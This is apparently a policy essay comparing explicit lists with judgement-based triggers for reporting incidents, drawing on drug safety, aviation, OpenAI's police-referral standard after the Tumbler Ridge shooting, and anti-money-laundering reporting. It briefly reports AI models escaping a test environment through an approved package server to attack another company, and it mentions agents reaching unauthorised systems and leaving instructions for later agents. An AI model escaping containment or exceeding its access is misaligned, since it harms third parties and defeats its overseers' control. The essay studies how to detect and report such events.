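Fear probably explains much of the over-reporting. A sponsor loses little by sending a useless report, but it may face a critical inspection or a lawsuit if it leaves out a real reaction. In a CTTI survey of 20 sponsors, respondents cited liability for missed dangers, rules that differ between countries, a lack of guidance and an unwillingness to overrule the doctor who had treated the patient. In *Sponsors' and investigative staffs' perceptions of the current investigational new drug safety*, Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017) found similar reasons through surveys and 20 interviews. The doctors and research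 staff who received the reports wanted fewer, better ones and hoped that sponsors would filter them.

Two companies said they had cut the number of reports they filed. At the CTTI meeting in 2015, Merck reported a 90% reduction. It had recruited doctors who supported the change, reviewed old reports, trained staff extensively on how much evidence of a cause was enough, and discussed individual cases openly. Eli Lilly reported reductions of 50% to 80%. Its development teams planned their safety assessments in advance, and a separate team compared events between the treatment groups. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show whether either company also stopped reporting some real reactions.

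The FDA's experience is a poor test of whether judgement works better than an explicit standard. The FDA changed the wording of its rule but left the penalties for not reporting in place, and its audit covers only one medical field. Neither account of the audit gives a comparable figure from before 2011, so the quality of reports may have improved somewhat from an even lower level. The figures do show that a regulator can ask for more judgement and still get reports that are filed almost automatically.

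Inconsistent decisions also remain a problem elsewhere. In *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, a British interview study, experienced trial staff said that sponsors differ from one another in how they handle safety reports, as do regulators.

### What a list makes easier

The paediatricians who disagreed about "reasonable suspicion" had to judge whether their doubt justified a report. A pilot who rejects a take-off doesn't have to make that kind of judgement, because two pilots who know the facts will agree that it happened. An employer can also teach staff a list with examples and test whether they have learned it. Such training probably helps explain why hospital staff reported patient falls so reliably.

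A list can also protect an employee from persuasion. If the engineer must report "a credible risk", a manager with a launch next week can argue, perhaps sincerely, that the risk isn't credible. The manager can't easily argue that an address is inside the approved range when it isn't. The engineer can also say that she has no choice but to report, which is more comfortable than telling her boss that she thinks they are wrong.

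A written standard also makes a report less of an accusation. Pilots must report rejected take-offs whether or not anyone made a mistake. But under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, an employee often has to suspect a colleague before reporting something.

A written standard also makes auditing much easier. An airline can search its flight data for rejected take-offs and compare them with the reports it received. An AI developer could do the same with network logs and calculate what share of forbidden connections staff reported. The developer couldn't make that comparison under a judgement trigger, because no log records what an employee believed.

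If software can find every forbidden connection for an audit, it can also report each one immediately, without waiting for an employee. Requiring employees to report therefore often adds least for the entries in the standard that are easiest to audit. Employees are still a useful backup when monitoring fails, and they can explain what the agent was supposed to be doing.

### How lists go wrong

A list can't include a danger that its writers didn't imagine. Aviation deals with this through broad entries and a voluntary channel, both of which depend on the personal judgement that the lists otherwise make less necessary. Staff given a list without a voluntary channel may reasonably conclude that anything missing from it doesn't matter. Some hospital staff apparently concluded this about a kind of harm missing from their mandatory list.

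People can also follow the wording of a standard without serving its purpose. In the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the models escaped through a server that relayed software packages to the test environment, and traffic to that server was presumably normal. An engineer who checked only for connections "outside the approved range" might have seen nothing unusual in the test machine's log while the models were attacking another company. A team tired of reports could also approve more addresses until the reports stop.

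Another weakness is that the author of a list may want it to be short. The European Commission wrote the aviation lists, and airlines can't remove an entry because it is embarrassing. An AI developer that writes its own list decides how much evidence of its own failures its staff must create. (A similar incentive arises when the law protects only reports of policy breaches, since a company can then reduce what is protected by weakening its policies.)

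The FDA encourages sponsors of drug trials to list, before a trial starts, common events that they will monitor as a group and not report one by one. One commenter called this a loophole for under-reporting. The FDA disagreed, arguing that naming the events in advance would make sponsors more vigilant. It also limited which events sponsors could list. In a long trial with elderly patients, a sponsor could list heart attacks, which are common at that age, but not acute narrow-angle glaucoma, a rare eye condition. The sponsor must still report heart attacks if they are more frequent in the group taking the drug.

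An AI developer could limit its exclusions in the same way. It might exempt failed connections to a well-known software library from individual reports, as long as someone outside the team counts them every week and reports any increase.

### Which AI events could a developer list today?

An event is suitable for a list if employees can recognise it when it happens, without working out someone's motives or predicting the consequences. The table applies this test to some events at AI developers. The entries are suggestions, and no developer is known to use this list.

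| Event | Possible entry | What the entry would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Any copy of the weights outside approved storage | Copying that leaves no trace staff can see |
| An agent reaches an unauthorised system | Any connection or login attempt outside the approved range | An attack through an approved server |
| A missing safeguard | Any test run without the required filter or monitoring | A safeguard that is on but doesn't work |
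| A skipped safety test | Any launch without a required test result | A test that ran but measured the wrong thing |
| A misleading evaluation | Any change to a test or its pass mark after the results are known | A weak method that the team chose at the start |
| Pressure to shade a result | Any completed test left out of the final report | A hint in conversation, or a softer summary of the same numbers |
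| A new kind of dangerous behaviour | None | Everything |

For the first four events, an entry can cover most of the cases that matter. It can also be much broader than California's SB 53, since a company has good reason to want to know about a stolen model before anyone is hurt.

The standard's entries for misleading evaluations and pressure cover only the visible signs of these problems. Suppose a team tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack, gives it too little time, and concludes that it can't. The test ran on schedule, the pass mark stayed the same and the report includes every result. A specialist might realise that the model would have succeeded with another hour, but she would have to rely on her own judgement to report it.

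Aviation lists something similar. Maintenance staff must report "misleading, incorrect or insufficient" maintenance data if it could lead to significant errors, and they must also report the wrong assessment of a serious defect. These entries work reasonably well in principle because engineers can check the data against an aircraft's approved designs and manuals. AI evaluations rarely have such a reference, because researchers run them to find out what a model can do.

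Pressure is hard to list for a different reason. A manager who asks "are you sure about this chart?" may be checking the work or asking for a different answer, and the wording doesn't show which. An entry such as "any request to change a conclusion" would cover ordinary scientific review and produce a report every day. The narrower entry on omitted tests would catch some cases, but careful managers would learn to leave the tests in and rewrite the summary instead.

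Some events are only visible when many results are compared, like the heart attacks in the osteoporosis trial. If a model does slightly worse on safety tests every week, no individual result deserves a report. A developer could require one team to compare results over time and report a decline of a set size, as Eli Lilly had a separate team compare treatment groups. The developer could then list this decline in its standard even though no single employee would notice it, but it would have to choose the size in advance.

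### How quickly can a list change?

A company can respond to these objections by adding whatever its list has missed, but standards in aviation and drug safety have often been slow to change.

| Standard | Dates | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation lists | Adopted in June 2015; current consolidated version from January 2022 | At least one amendment in six and a half years |
| International standard for drugs on sale | November 2003; revision adopted in September 2025 | Almost 22 years |
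| EU guideline on reports of suspected drug reactions | July 2012, September 2014, July 2017 | Two to three years |
| FDA rule on clinical trials | Proposed in March 2003; final in September 2010 | Seven and a half years from proposal to rule |

The long gap between revisions for drugs on sale partly reflects the need for many countries to agree. The latest revision includes rules on social media, health apps and other digital platforms, and took effect in Europe only in March 2026. Europe's own guideline, EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2017), was revised faster, which shows that regulators can revise a guideline every few years.

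Even a finished rule may need a lot of explanation. The FDA issued guidance on its 2010 rule in 2012. It published a new draft for sponsors in June 2021 and finalized it in December 2025 as *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), which still includes advice on when a comparison between groups of patients should lead to a report.

AI models change much faster than aircraft or the rules for drugs. A list that a government revises every six years would miss several generations of models. A developer can revise an internal list faster because it doesn't have to consult other countries or wait for a legislature. Anthropic gave staff a revised version of its noncompliance policy about two months after publishing the original. But a company can also delete an inconvenient entry just as quickly, so it matters who has to approve a change and whether staff can see what was removed.

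Revising the list quickly also depends on somebody reporting an event that isn't on it yet. If an agent leaves instructions for later agents in a shared file, the company can add "any instructions from one agent to another outside the assigned task" within days. But the employee who finds the file must first decide, without an entry to guide her, that it is worth reporting.

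## What happened when OpenAI staff and its police-referral standard disagreed?

In June 2025 some OpenAI employees wanted to warn the police about a ChatGPT user, but the company decided the case did not meet its standard for a police referral. Eight months later the user killed eight people. OpenAI has confirmed this outline, but the details of the internal argument come from press reports and lawsuits.

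The standard governs when the company tells the police about a user. It is separate from OpenAI's Raising Concerns policy, which covers what staff report about the company and each other.

### From the first flag to the shooting

In *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*, O'Leary (2026) told the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the user's account and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy, but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

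The Wall Street Journal first reported the disagreement among staff. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the company decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

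The user got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found the account only after the shooting, when her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user shot her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police in 2025.

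### Credible but not imminent

The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded in June 2025 that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". Even if the investigators did conclude this, that finding alone would not meet the standard, which also required the risk to be imminent. The attack came eight months later. The staff could have been right about the danger, and the managers right that the case did not meet the standard as written.

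It is therefore unclear what the employees who wanted to call the police disagreed with. They may have thought the chats met the standard, in which case OpenAI needed clearer examples of what "imminent" meant. Or they may have thought the standard was too strict, in which case training in how to apply it would not have helped.

OpenAI has also described the standard in two different ways. The spokeswoman spoke of a credible and imminent *risk*, while O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent *planning*. Someone can be dangerous without having a plan, or can have one and not type it into a chatbot, so reviewers who looked for a plan would have applied a narrower test than the one the spokeswoman described.

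### How OpenAI loosened the standard

In the letter, dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" to account for users who could pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary also wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer to police the account it had banned in June 2025.

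OpenAI has described the standard in several ways:

| Date | What OpenAI would refer | How firm the statement was |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as OpenAI described it after the shooting | A "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | A minimum for referral |
| August 2025 | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | OpenAI "may refer" |
| February 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk", even if the user names no target, means or timing | OpenAI would refer the 2025 account |
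| April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI notifies the police |

By April 2026 OpenAI had dropped the words "serious physical" and replaced "may" with a plain statement of what it does, but it had kept "imminent". If OpenAI would now refer the same account eight months before an attack, as it says, its reviewers must be reading "imminent" more loosely or relying on signs of danger that don't point to a date. Since the main phrase barely changed, the difference must lie in the detailed guidance and the people who apply it. OpenAI says it assesses serious cases with "structured criteria", but its public description doesn't list them.

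The date of the change is also unclear. O'Leary dated it to "several months ago", which suggests that it came before the shooting. Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the new criteria were in force by the end of 2025, they called for reporting an account OpenAI had already banned, and apparently nobody reopened the case. Any employer that widens its reporting standard has this problem with cases it closed under the old one. Canada later asked OpenAI to review previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

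OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because the company knew by then what the user had done. A better test would be to give reviewers a mix of old cases without telling them how each one ended.

Canadian politicians were not satisfied. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, told the technology news site BetaKit that he had not yet seen a detailed plan (*Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when those that miss them seem to face no consequences. He wanted one national minimum for all companies. Canada's privacy law did not require companies to tell the police about troubling behaviour.

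### Over 200 referrals in three months

Complaints from OpenAI staff went beyond one user, as Wells later reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*. According to Inshorts' summary, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, employees at one meeting pushed the company to alert the authorities in more than its usual 15 to 30 cases a year. The legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

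Referrals now seem to be far more common. In a post published on 30 October 2026, "Community safety report and new protections for teens", OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). At that rate it would make more than 800 a year, over 26 times the upper end of the older range.

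That comparison is rough because the older range comes from the press and the two figures may not count the same things. OpenAI gave no number for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from the looser criteria and how much from better detection or more users. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests or charges.

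The count is even weaker evidence of whether the extra referrals were justified. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or led to the jailing of an innocent man.

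OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to a breakdown of referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already gives a count of child-safety reports, with 126,597 sent from January to June 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. American law requires online services to report known child sexual abuse material. An image of abuse is also usually much easier to recognise than an intention to kill, so comparing that count with the number of police referrals can't show whether OpenAI is too cautious about violence.

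### Who overruled whom?

By late September 2026, the shooting had led to 38 lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). Families of victims filed seven in April, and people who were at the school filed thirty on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. No court had tested the plaintiffs' factual claims, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court.

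*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the Canadian police. The plaintiffs say the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and politics, overruled it. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. The plaintiffs make that claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't yet claim direct knowledge.

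British Columbia also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. It cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province's claim is therefore not independent of the newspaper's reporting.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon told Bond that he oversees the investigators and the legal department himself, and denied that political or public relations factors play any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

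If the investigators recommended a referral and an executive refused, the case is mainly about who gets to apply a standard. It is mainly about what the standard required if the investigators themselves concluded that the chats did not meet it. The dozen employees in the press reports may also have disagreed among themselves.

The law could override OpenAI's standard. The province relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which a psychotherapist's patient had killed a woman. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they conclude, or should conclude by their profession's standards, that a patient is seriously dangerous. Sharma notes that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. If one did, OpenAI could not avoid liability just by showing that it had followed its own threshold.

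The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If a court accepts this, companies that publish a reporting standard could be easier to sue than companies that promise nothing, which would give other developers a reason to stay vague.

### The privacy case for a high bar

OpenAI had faced the opposite complaint in 2025. When it disclosed that human reviewers might refer some conversations to the police, many people were furious that it would do so at all, Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. That September, the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

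Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned after the shooting that a lower, mandatory threshold could harm privacy. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Geist sees no significant difference between such a threshold and having Google monitor people's emails and report on them. The sociologist Mike Zajko adds that AI companies already hold vast amounts of highly sensitive information and have great discretion over how they use it. Requiring them to share it with the police would make that problem worse.

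Some of the harm would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their own child in the bath. A system that looks for violence has to distinguish people who are role-playing or describing a fantasy from people who are serious, and Leyton-Brown expects any such system to make mistakes.

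These are good reasons for a high bar before a company calls the police, but much weaker reasons for one on reports inside a company. Armed officers may come to a novelist's door if OpenAI reports him or her to the police. If the engineer with the strange log reports a fake server, her security team loses an hour.

### What one case can show about employer-set standards

According to public accounts, OpenAI employees noticed the chats, discussed them and took their concerns to managers. The case is therefore poor evidence that a written standard makes employees keep quiet. It does show that a standard can prevent a warning from being passed to the police even after it has reached people with the power to act on it.

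The case also shows a drawback of tying a standard to specific facts. Two reviewers can agree on whether a user has mentioned a target, means and timing, but a dangerous user can leave out all three. OpenAI responded by giving more weight to expert judgement, which may catch more dangerous users but makes its decisions harder for outsiders to predict or check.

The case can't settle how high an AI developer should set the threshold for reports about itself, because the police referral concerned a customer and no employee had accused the company of breaking a law or its safety framework. When a report is about the company's own conduct, managers have a stronger motive to read a standard narrowly, and the report usually doesn't expose a stranger's private conversations.

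People outside OpenAI also don't know how the other cases ended. This one became public because eight people died. Other users may have written similar things, lost their accounts and never hurt anyone. Because attacks are rare, there could be very many such users for each attacker. Some users whom OpenAI never referred to the police may also have committed crimes that nobody has linked to ChatGPT.

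British Columbia claims that the shooting would not have happened if OpenAI had listened to its reviewers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. That is possible, but the police would have had to find the user, take the warning seriously and do something that prevented a shooting eight months later.

The chats may settle part of the dispute. If the messages from June 2025 already named a target or a date, the reviewers misapplied even the old standard. In September the province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By November the press was quoting some of ChatGPT's replies (e.g. Follman, 2026, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*). The province plans to amend its complaint once it has the full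 logs.

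## Which trigger yields more false alarms, and which more silence?

OpenAI's looser criteria for police referrals should catch some future attackers whom the old criteria would have missed, but they will also lead to more referrals of people who would never have hurt anyone. An AI developer faces the same trade-off when it decides what staff must report about its models.

A narrow list of reportable events usually produces the fewest false alarms and the most silence. It can still be the better choice if staff rarely act on their own judgement, or if nobody has time to read what they send. Signal detection theory, which sorts outcomes into hits, misses and false alarms, helps to show when a narrow list is the better choice.

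### Sensitivity and threshold

Staff can fail to tell serious cases from harmless ones, or they can tell them apart well enough but report too readily or too rarely. Sensitivity is the ability to tell them apart. Researchers measure it as *d′* ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between the average serious case and the average harmless one on a scale of how worrying cases look. A *d′* of zero means staff can do no better than guess. The threshold is the point on the scale at which they start to report.

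Better training, or a tool that traces server addresses, can raise sensitivity and so reduce both misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, measured both false alarms and silence in the reporting of child abuse and neglect in the United States. They compared official records with a national estimate of how many children had been maltreated or were in danger of it.

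| California, 2010 | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Children reported, per 1,000 | 116.7 | 39.6 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Maltreated children whom the system found | 46% | 26% |
| Other children reported | 10% | 3% |

The system was almost equally good at recognising maltreatment in the two groups, but it had a much lower threshold for Black children. It therefore found a larger share of the maltreated ones and also investigated about three times as many families without confirming anything. (Mumpower and McClelland caution that poverty or other factors may explain the difference, and that an unconfirmed report isn't always wrong.)

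Lowering a threshold also brings diminishing returns. In California, the system produced about four false alarms for each maltreated child it found. Finding one more child would have meant another six to eight false alarms.

The share of serious cases found also depends on which cases count as serious. Across the country in 2009, the system found 59% of maltreated children if only those who had already come to harm are counted, but 26% if those in danger are included. An AI developer that counted only incidents with actual harm could likewise look much better at catching serious incidents without anyone behaving differently.

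### Where should the threshold be?

The best threshold depends on how common serious cases are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the value of a threshold as the sum of the four possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The threshold with the highest value satisfies:

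*L* = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*A* / *M*]

- *b* is the base rate, the share of observations that are serious.
- *A* is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct silence.
- *M* is how much worse a miss is than a hit.
- *L* is the strength of evidence at which staff should start to report. An *L* of 10 means evidence that turns up ten times as often in serious cases as in harmless ones.

Suppose 2% of odd observations at an AI developer are serious, a false alarm takes the security team one hour, and a miss does as much damage as 100 wasted hours. Then *L* is 49 × 1/100, or about 0.5, so staff should report even evidence that is twice as common in harmless cases as in serious ones.

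By the same rule, staff should report whenever the chance that a case is serious exceeds *A* / (*A* + *M*), which here is 1/101, or about 1%. An engineer who waits until she is 50% sure acts as if an hour of the security team's time mattered as much as a missed break-in. Most of the paediatricians in the Pennsylvania survey would call a suspicion reasonable only at a probability of at least 40%. That threshold makes sense only if missing an abused child is at most one and a half times as bad as a needless report.

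The base rate affects how likely a given log is to be serious. If the engineer's log has an *L* of 10 and 2% of cases are serious, the chance that hers is serious is about 17%, well above the threshold. If only one case in 1,000 is serious, the chance for the same log is about 1%, and it makes almost no difference whether she reports it.

### Three rules for the same observations

To compare the triggers, suppose staff at an AI developer see 1,000 odd things a year, and 20 of them are serious.

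Under a judgement trigger, staff report 60% of the serious cases and 5% of the harmless ones. If the company instead writes a list of what to report, the list covers 8 of the 20 serious cases. Staff report 95% of those 8, along with the 1% of harmless cases that happen to match an entry. If the company tells staff to report anything odd, they report 90% of the serious cases and 20% of the harmless ones.

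| | Judgement | List | Anything odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases reported | 12 | 7.6 | 18 |
| Serious cases missed | 8 | 12.4 | 2 |
| False alarms | 49 | 9.8 | 196 |
| Share of reports that are serious | 20% | 44% | 8% |
| Serious cases found if investigators read 100 reports | 12 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

The last row assumes that investigators pick reports at random when they can't read them all. Under the "anything odd" rule they receive 214 reports and read fewer than half, so they find 8.4 of the 18 serious cases. Staff report a larger number of serious cases under this rule than under the others, but investigators find fewer than they would under a judgement trigger.

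All three rules have a *d′* of about 2, so the example mostly compares thresholds. It assumes that no rule makes staff much better at recognising danger, though in practice a list might.

The totals also don't show that the two triggers miss events differently. If a serious type of event happens three times, and staff using their judgement have an independent 60% chance of reporting it each time, the company has a 94% chance of hearing about it at least once. If staff report only what is on a list, and the list doesn't cover that type, the company won't hear about it however often it happens. Judgement loses some of this advantage if people get used to an event, because one failure to report it then makes the next more likely.

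### What would change the ranking?

Small changes to the invented numbers can put a different rule on top.

| Assumption | In the example | What reverses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases on the list | 8 of 20 | At 13 or more, the list catches more than judgement |
| Serious cases reported under judgement | 60% | Below 38%, the list catches more |
| Harmless cases that match the list | 1% | Above 5%, the list produces more false alarms than judgement |
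| Reports that investigators can read | 100 | With 143 or more, "anything odd" finds the most; with fewer than 39, the list does |

The 60% is probably the most doubtful number. Staff in the 2012 American hospital study reported 14% of harm to patients. At that rate, a judgement trigger would produce reports of about 3 of the 20 serious cases, fewer than half as many as the list would. Staff at AI developers may report a larger or smaller share than hospital staff did, and no public data show which.

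The assumption that investigators pick reports at random is also pessimistic. The value of the "anything odd" rule depends heavily on triage. If a quick first look let investigators discard just a third of the false alarms without losing a serious case, they would find as many serious cases under this rule as under judgement.

The best trigger also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If investigators can read every report, the list does the least harm overall when a miss is less than about 9 times as bad as a false alarm, judgement does when it is between 9 and about 25 times as bad, and "anything odd" does above that. A missed theft of model weights is surely more than 25 times as bad as a wasted hour, so the case for a narrow trigger inside a company depends almost entirely on how many reports its investigators can handle.

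### Why bigger fines can make reports less useful

A false alarm can cost more than an hour if it makes people take the next report less seriously. Takáts showed with a model of banks that this can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. The model has four steps:

1. A bank pays to check a transfer. The check either raises a red flag or doesn't, and it is usually right.
2. The bank decides whether to report the transfer, which also costs a little.
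3. The government sees whether there is a report, but not how suspicious the bank was. It investigates harder where money laundering is more likely.
4. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a needless report.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 transfers are money laundering, and that the check flags 80 of those and 180 honest ones. If the bank reports only the 260 flagged transfers, 31% of its reports concern laundering. Of the other 740 transfers, 2.7% are laundering.

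In the model, the government's effort is proportional to these probabilities. If we assume for simplicity that its chance of exposing a case equals the corresponding probability, it exposes about 25 of the 100 cases, nearly all of them among the reported transfers.

The bank still risks a fine on each transfer it doesn't report. There is a 2.7% chance that the transfer is laundering and a 2.7% chance that the government would find out, so the risk is about 0.07%. If a report costs $100, the bank will report all 1,000 transfers, including the unflagged ones, once the fine exceeds about $137,000.

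The government then learns nothing from a report, because every transfer has one. It has to treat every transfer as 10% likely to be laundering and exposes only 10 of the 100 cases, as few as if the bank had reported nothing. A fine can also be too small. If a check costs $50, a fine below about $35,000 won't make the bank carry out any checks.

Oddly, this means fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder anyway, which raises the bank's risk of a fine even if the amount stays the same. Takáts therefore considers the larger fines after the attacks of 11 September 2001 an understandable mistake.

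Takáts proposes lower fines and a "safe harbour", a period in which banks with a good reporting record would face no fines. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, since every report makes the others slightly less informative. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so that each bank would still have a reason to hold back weak reports.

### Does the "crying wolf" effect happen?

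American figures up to 2004 fit the model. Fines by FinCEN, the agency that receives suspicious activity reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings of these reports by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

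But these are national totals, and prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as moving staff to terrorism work. Evidence from individual banks suggests the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Moderate pressure can evidently produce more good reports, as Takáts's model also predicts when penalties stay below the upper limit.

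The model applies better to AI companies that report to governments than to employees who report to their companies. The daily fines in the proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act could make a company report everything that might conceivably qualify. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic faces no clear penalty for silence, so fear of punishment is unlikely to make her report too much. Adding a "fee" to each report, such as an hour of paperwork, would be a mistake, because without a penalty for silence she would report less.

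An engineer can also avoid much of the dilution by saying how worried she is. In the model, the bank's reports become useless because they don't show how suspicious the bank is. If she notes that the server was "probably fake, but I couldn't trace it", the security team has a reason to read another report first.

### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands and the United States both gave banks more room for judgement, with opposite results. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, explain that early money-laundering laws used fixed criteria, such as requiring banks to report every transaction above a certain amount. Honest customers often exceeded the limit, while criminals could keep their transactions just below it. Many governments therefore told banks to use their own judgement about which transactions were suspicious and report those, expecting fewer and better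 reports.

In most countries the number of reports rose and the quality of the information fell, but in the Netherlands the number fell and quality seems to have improved. Unger and van Waarden infer the improvement from money laundering convictions, which were relatively much more common there than in the United States in the years before their study. This evidence is indirect, since convictions also depend on prosecutors and courts.

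Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference mainly to legal culture. American banks expected harsh penalties and lawsuits, while Dutch banks had a more cooperative relationship with the authorities. The United States also kept its fixed rule for cash transactions above $10,000 when it introduced reports based on suspicion in 1996, so American banks then had two reporting duties, which may explain part of the difference.

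The low Dutch numbers didn't last. In 2022 DNB, the Dutch central bank, wrote that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks had "risen sharply". By then DNB had gained more enforcement powers and banks had worked hard to improve their compliance. The increase fits the idea that pressure drives reporting, although stricter checks on customers may also have uncovered more crime.

The Dutch case also shows that a list can produce many false alarms. A rule to report every transaction above a set amount is explicit, but it catches many harmless transactions. An AI developer would have the same problem if it required a report of every failed login by an agent.

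### Half a million British reports

A low trigger based on personal judgement can produce many reports, as it has in Britain. Businesses there filed 463,938 suspicious activity reports between April 2017 and March 2018, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Suspicious Activity Reports*. Of these, 22,691 were requests for consent to go ahead with a transaction. The authorities needed more information in 12% of the consent cases and considered 10% seriously deficient.

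The Law Commission at one stage proposed a stricter trigger, "reasonable grounds to suspect", to reduce the number of weak reports, as Legal Futures' *Bid to reduce “low-quality” money laundering reports* describes. In the Law Commission's sample, only about 32 of 100 ordinary reports showed reasonable grounds. If those reports were typical, the stricter test would have excluded about 300,000 of the year's 441,000 ordinary reports. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 255,000 to 340,000.

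The actual drop would probably be smaller. Some businesses would explain their grounds better, and others would keep sending reports to be safe, as drug companies did after the FDA asked for more judgement. The sample also does not show how many of the excluded reports would have helped catch a criminal. A payment that looks only slightly odd to one bank may complete a pattern that the police can see across five banks.

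The range of crimes covered also added to the volume of reports. British law covers the proceeds of any crime, and solicitors complained that they had to report matters such as planning breaches in large business deals. The Law Commission found that this broad definition contributed to the number of low-quality reports but declined to narrow it, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission rejects lawyers’ plea to narrow AML reporting*. OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern is similarly broad. Even a precise trigger would produce a flood of reports if the duty covered every biased answer.

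In 2019 the Law Commission recommended official guidance and an advisory board to measure how well the system works. The barrister Jonathan Fisher called this a missed opportunity for "robust statutory change" and blamed defensive reporting on the unclear threshold. In its *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024), the Home Office accepted 13 of the 19 recommendations, some only in part.

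### Pennsylvania after the Sandusky case

Pennsylvania widened its duty to report child abuse after the conviction of Jerry Sandusky, a former Penn State football coach who had abused boys for years. The main changes, which took effect in January 2015, made more people responsible for reporting, increased the penalties for failing to report and broadened the definition of abuse. According to ATrainCEU's *Pennsylvania*, a training course for people with a duty to report, the threshold for physical abuse was lowered from "serious" injury or "severe" pain to "bodily" injury or "substantial" pain.

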